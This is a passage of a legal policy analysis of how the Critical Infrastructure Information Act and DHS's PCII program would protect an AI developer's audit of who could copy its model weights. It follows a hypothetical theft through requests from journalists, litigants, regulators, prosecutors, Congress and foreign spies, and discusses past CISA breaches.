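The list includes no terms of participation in Gold Eagle. The four agencies may have no such document, or CISA may keep it.

For Exemption 3, the government relied on the 2015 sharing act, not the CII Act. That claim looks weak for the framework, because the act protects threat indicators and defensive measures that someone shares, and the framework is a set of procedures the government wrote. The trusted partners' names come from developers' confidential customer lists, which fit Exemption 4 much better than a law about cyber threats. The claim of classification is also odd, since in August a White House official had reportedly described the framework as unclassified.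 Agencies can classify a record after someone requests it, but only under stricter conditions.

If the government is willing to read the 2015 act this broadly, critics have reason to worry about how it would use a broader CII Act. An agency can withhold a record under either law without showing that disclosure would cause harm. If Congress made Commerce a covered agency, officials might cite the CII Act to withhold any message that mentioned a developer's submission. An amendment could guard against this by stating that the act does not protect the government's criteria, its decisions or the names of companies that receive special access.

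The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

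## What the protection would and would not stop: one disclosure followed through

Suppose an AI developer hires an outside firm in January to check who can copy the weights of its main model. The audit finds that 40 employees could do so without setting off an alarm. The developer submits the audit to the PCII program, and CISA validates it in April. In June the developer sells shares to the public. In September someone copies the weights, along with a custom version the developer had trained on a bank's confidential data.

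News of the theft gets out within days, and several people want the audit. Whether such an audit meets the definition of CII is debatable, but we assume here that it does.

| Who wants the audit | Main provision | Likely result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Subparagraph (A) | CISA refuses to release it | No federal court has tested the exemption |
| State attorney general | Subparagraph (E) and section 673(c) | No use of CISA's copy in a civil case, but the state can subpoena the developer | Whether a civil court would admit the developer's copy |
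| Customer who sues | Subparagraph (C) and section 673(c) | Gets the developer's other records and testimony, and perhaps the audit | What "used directly" covers |
| Shareholder who sues | Subparagraph (C) and the securities exclusion | The same, plus free use of the offering documents | Whether the exclusion reaches an audit that investors saw |
| Federal Trade Commission | Subparagraph (D) and section 29.3(b) of the rule | Has to demand the developer's own records | Whether officials who have read the audit can ignore it |
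| Prosecutor | Subparagraph (D) | Gets it | How much comes out at trial |
| Congressional committee | Subparagraph (D) | Probably gets it | Whether the executive branch has to hand it over |
| Rival or foreign service | Section 673(f) | A leaker in the government risks prison, but a hacker abroad has little to fear | How well the government guards its copy |

### The journalist

If a journalist sent CISA a FOIA request for any report from the developer about the security of its weights, CISA would refuse under Exemption 3. It might also decline to say whether it has such a report, because subparagraph (A) covers the submitter's identity. DHS's *Using & Disseminating PCII* allows officials to mention submissions from a region or sector unless someone could easily deduce who sent them, as in a county with only one electric utility. There are so few frontier AI developers that even confirming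 "an audit from an AI company" could reveal who submitted it.

The act does not bind the developer or its staff, however. An engineer who tells the journalist about the 40 employees may breach a confidentiality agreement but commits no crime under the CII Act. The developer can also publish the audit, since DHS lets submitters use their own copies as they see fit.

### The state attorney general

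A state attorney general suspects that the developer misled customers about its security and wants to seek civil penalties. The attorney general cannot use CISA's copy of the disclosure for this, because a state may use PCII only to protect infrastructure or in criminal matters. If the state opens a criminal investigation instead, the Code of Federal Regulations allows disclosure as long as a federal law enforcement official coordinates it. The same provision covers criminal investigations by foreign governments, which a developer with offices abroad may not expect.

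The attorney general can also subpoena the developer's own copy, a power that section 673(c) preserves. DHS's ban on using retained copies applies to court proceedings, so it does not seem to cover a subpoena issued before any lawsuit. The state could then read the audit and follow its leads, even if a judge later excluded the document from the case.

### The bank that sues

The bank sues the developer because the developer promised in their contract that only a few people could reach the bank's custom model. Subparagraph (C) should defeat a subpoena for CISA's copy of the audit.

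The bank then asks the developer for the audit. The developer can cite DHS's rule and its 2016 guidance, in which DHS said that copies a submitter keeps are generally "not available for disclosure in civil litigation." But CISA's current instructions contradict this, and the developer's position is fairly weak because it commissioned the audit for its own use before sending it to CISA.

Even if the developer wins that argument, the bank can demand other evidence:

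- access logs that show who could download the weights, and when
- messages in which security staff discussed the problem
- board minutes and budget requests about fixing it
- records of earlier security tests

The developer never submitted these, so section 673(c) leaves them open to discovery. But a message that quotes two pages of the audit might count as a partial copy under DHS's rule, and a judge could order the developer to black out the quotation and produce the rest.

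The bank's lawyers can also question the developer's staff under oath. An engineer who knows how many people could copy the weights in June must give the number if asked, even if it also appears in the audit.

Legal privilege is a separate defense, and subparagraph (F) preserves only a privilege that already exists. If the developer's lawyers ordered the audit to prepare for a lawsuit, a court might shield it. A routine security check is harder to protect. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the company would have commissioned a similar report even without litigation.

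The developer can also consent to the audit's use, perhaps to show that it had looked for weaknesses and had cut the number of employees with undetected access from 40 to 15 by September. A judge would probably not let it rely on the favorable pages and withhold the others.

### Shareholders and the prospectus

The shareholders' case is the most pressing for real AI developers, because several are selling shares or preparing to. Anthropic filed publicly for a Nasdaq listing on 26 October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts it as the second giant AI offering, after SpaceX's in June, and says OpenAI's is expected next year. In the filing, Anthropic tells investors about 93 pages' worth of risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

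A company can be liable for describing a known problem as a mere possibility, even in a long list of risks. Suppose the hypothetical developer's June prospectus said that the company strictly limited access to its weights, but warned that a thief could still steal them. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue over a materially misleading registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They would argue that the company did not strictly limit access, because 40 employees had undetected access to the weights.

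The warning about theft might not protect the developer. In 2023 the federal appeals court in San Francisco let shareholders pursue claims that Facebook had presented the misuse of user data as hypothetical when it had already happened. The developer has a better defense than Facebook did, because in June it knew of a weakness but not of a theft. That defense helps little with the claim about strict limits.

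The CII Act does not help the developer much here. In the U.S. Code, its securities exclusion covers "any disclosure or writing" that accompanied the solicitation of an offer or a sale of securities. The exclusion matters more for papers that investors see in private than for the prospectus, which is public and would not be CII anyway. If the developer showed the audit to a pension fund that was considering a large purchase, the fund could argue in a later suit that the act no longer protects the audit. It is unclear whether only the fund's copy would lose protection or CISA's copy would too.

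The exclusion for documents filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refers to filings made "pursuant to section 78l(i) of title 15," which concerns securities issued by banks. On a strict reading, it might not cover an AI developer's filings. This should rarely matter, because most of those filings are public and the exclusion for offering documents covers the prospectus.

Submitting the audit to CISA also does not satisfy any duty to inform the SEC or investors. The developer could have met that duty without publishing details that would help thieves, for example by saying that a recent review had found gaps in its controls on employee access. Someone who has read the audit should therefore check the prospectus before it goes out.

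Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's filing closely and concluded that it plays down the danger of AI itself "quite a lot." After a theft, shareholders' lawyers would read a developer's statements about security just as closely and compare them with its internal records. Those records would exist whether or not the developer had told CISA, so the submission adds little to its exposure in a securities suit.

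### The regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punishes companies for misleading claims about data security. The ban on collateral regulatory use would stop the FTC from using CISA's copy to seek a penalty, but the FTC could still demand the developer's own records, as the state attorney general did.

If the thief took the weights abroad in breach of export controls, investigators at the Bureau of Industry and Security could use the audit in a criminal case but not to support a civil fine. But an investigation that begins as criminal may end in a civil settlement. By then the investigators would have read the audit, and the developer would struggle to prove that it had influenced the fine.

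### The prosecutor

Prosecutors can get the audit fairly easily. DHS's *PCII Protections from Disclosure* says the act requires the program to release PCII to law enforcement agencies that request it for a criminal case. A federal official who discloses it for this purpose must notify the program in writing. The developer will probably be glad to help, since the list of 40 people who could have copied the weights would help investigators identify suspects.

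If prosecutors charge one of them, the defendant will want the audit too, because it shows that 39 colleagues had the same opportunity. Prosecutors generally have to give the defense evidence that favors the accused, so the audit may reach the defendant's lawyers, and part of it may come out at trial. A judge can limit who sees the audit, but the developer cannot count on that when submitting it.

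The exception for criminal cases also isn't limited to crimes against the submitter. If the developer's executives lied to investors about its security, prosecutors could use the audit against them.

### The congressional committee

A congressional committee with jurisdiction over the matter can receive the audit without the developer's consent. DHS's guidance describes this too as a duty to release PCII on request, although President Bush did not read the act that way when he signed it.

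A committee that asks CISA for the audit may have to wait in any case. In July 2024 Senator Charles Grassley asked CISA for records about a break-in at the agency. Grassley (2025) complained the following March that CISA's reply had left four questions unanswered and three partly answered. Those records concerned CISA's own security, not PCII, but a request for the audit could meet the same resistance. The committee could subpoena the developer instead.

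Once the committee has the audit, CISA has little control over it. DHS said it would make sure recipients were authorized and trained, but it could do nothing to a senator who read the audit aloud at a hearing, because the Constitution protects what members say in official proceedings.

### What a foreign intelligence service could attempt

A foreign intelligence service could use the audit to plan a second theft, because it shows which employees to bribe or threaten and which way of copying the weights avoids the alarms.

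PCII is unclassified, and its background checks and storage rules are fairly light. By contrast, officials need a security clearance to see classified documents, which the government keeps in approved safes and on networks separate from the public internet.

The requirements for PCII relax further in an emergency. Under DHS's 2016 guidance, an official can become a temporary user by reading the cover sheet, informally agreeing to follow the rules and promising to take the training within 30 days. DHS also said officials might share PCII by cell phone in an emergency. These exceptions are sensible if a dam is failing and rescuers need its plans. They are much riskier for the audit, and officials might invoke them if a leading AI model were stolen.

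The digital protections are better. CISA (2024) lists the CISA Gateway among the systems that support storing and sharing PCII. CISA (2021) says the Gateway encrypts its data, limits access by role and runs in a government cloud, and that staff test it by attacking it. CISA also aims to fix serious software flaws within 15 days. These measures should stop most criminals, but the 15-day target does not help against a flaw that has no fix yet.

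### Past breaches

In January 2024 an intruder entered the Gateway through flaws of that kind in Ivanti's remote access software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA had applied Ivanti's temporary measures on 11 January and ran Ivanti's checking tool every day, but the intruder got around both. Ivanti released a patch on 31 January, five days after CISA discovered the break-in.

This breach is the most relevant because the Gateway holds vulnerability assessments and CISA requires all Gateway users to have PCII certification. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told Grassley that August that the agency had seen no sign of anyone improperly viewing or taking records.

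The intruder also reached the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, where chemical plants had filed security plans under a mandatory program. DHS told Congress that it could not rule out with high confidence that the intruder had stolen data, because the "antiquated" system gave it limited visibility. In a letter to the affected companies dated 20 June, CISA (2024) said the intruder might have had access to their security vulnerability assessments and site security plans. These documents were not PCII, but they closely resemble the developer's audit.

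If something similar happened to PCII, the developer might never find out. CISA must notify submitters only if it determines that a loss or leak "has occurred," and being unable to rule out a theft may not meet that test.

In one of two more incidents in 2026, hackers entered the Homeland Security Information Network, which DHS, other agencies and companies use to share sensitive but unclassified information (DiMolfetta, *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say*, 2026). Analysts twice dismissed the alarms as false, which gave the hackers about three weeks inside, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* (2026). The hackers stole files of login credentials and deleted logs, and investigators had not established what else they took. GAO is reviewing the breach and is expected to criticize DHS for its delay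 in telling Congress, according to DiMolfetta's *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (2026).

CISA calls the network's infrastructure section the primary system through which owners and government agencies work together. It lets them share documents, but there is no public evidence that it held PCII.

In the other incident, a contractor put CISA's internal passwords and cloud keys in a public online repository, where they stayed for almost six months. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the files included administrative credentials for three government cloud servers, and that CISA took more than 48 hours to cancel the keys after learning of the leak. CISA said its logs showed that nobody had used the credentials outside its own systems and that no customer or mission data was exposed.

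None of these incidents proves that anyone stole PCII. But an intruder got into one of the program's main systems, and the department could not determine what intruders had taken from the chemical tool or the information network. A developer that fears a foreign intelligence service should assume the service could obtain CISA's copy if it tried hard enough.

The same service could also try to obtain the copy held by the developer or its auditor, so submitting the audit to CISA gives it a second target. This adds little risk if the developer guards the audit no better than CISA does, but a lot if the developer keeps the only other copy on a computer with no network connection.

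### Filing less, filing later or using a classified channel

The developer should at least consider withholding the audit until it has fixed the problem. CISA can do little about who has access to a company's files, and a thief gains much less from an audit of a flaw that the developer has already fixed. Other developers could still learn from the audit if CISA issued an anonymous warning. Waiting is a bad idea if there are signs of an intruder, because CISA may be able to connect them with attacks on other companies.

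Removing detail is often the better choice. The developer could tell CISA that 40 employees could copy the weights through a backup system without triggering an alarm, and leave out the employees' names, the system's address and the exact steps. That is enough to warn other developers. The CII Act would not protect the omitted details, but the developer would not have given the government a copy of them.

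The developer could also give the most sensitive part by telephone or in person. The written follow-up has to include a document that "memorializes the nature" of what it said, and a short note might satisfy this without repeating the details. But a vague note would make it harder to prove later what the developer had submitted, and officials may take fuller notes of their own.

A classified channel makes most sense when the developer suspects a foreign government and needs to hear what American intelligence agencies know. The developer cannot classify its own audit, since only the government can classify information, and only information it owns, produces or controls. Some of the developer's staff would need clearances to take part. The CII Act would not apply unless the developer also filed with the PCII program.

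Some evidence suggests that classified systems are safer. DHS said it had no indication that the information network breach affected classified networks. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a source who said classified systems were unaffected when hackers entered an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in November 2026. But the government might not announce a breach of a classified system, and insiders such as Edward Snowden have taken large numbers of classified documents.

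In the hypothetical, the developer could have sent CISA a one-page summary without the names in January and submitted the full audit only after cutting off the unnecessary access. If it had found signs of a foreign intruder in the meantime, it could have asked the FBI or the NSA for a classified meeting. These steps would not have kept its internal records from the bank or its shareholders, but a spy who broke into CISA's systems that spring would not have found a list of 40 employees to approach.
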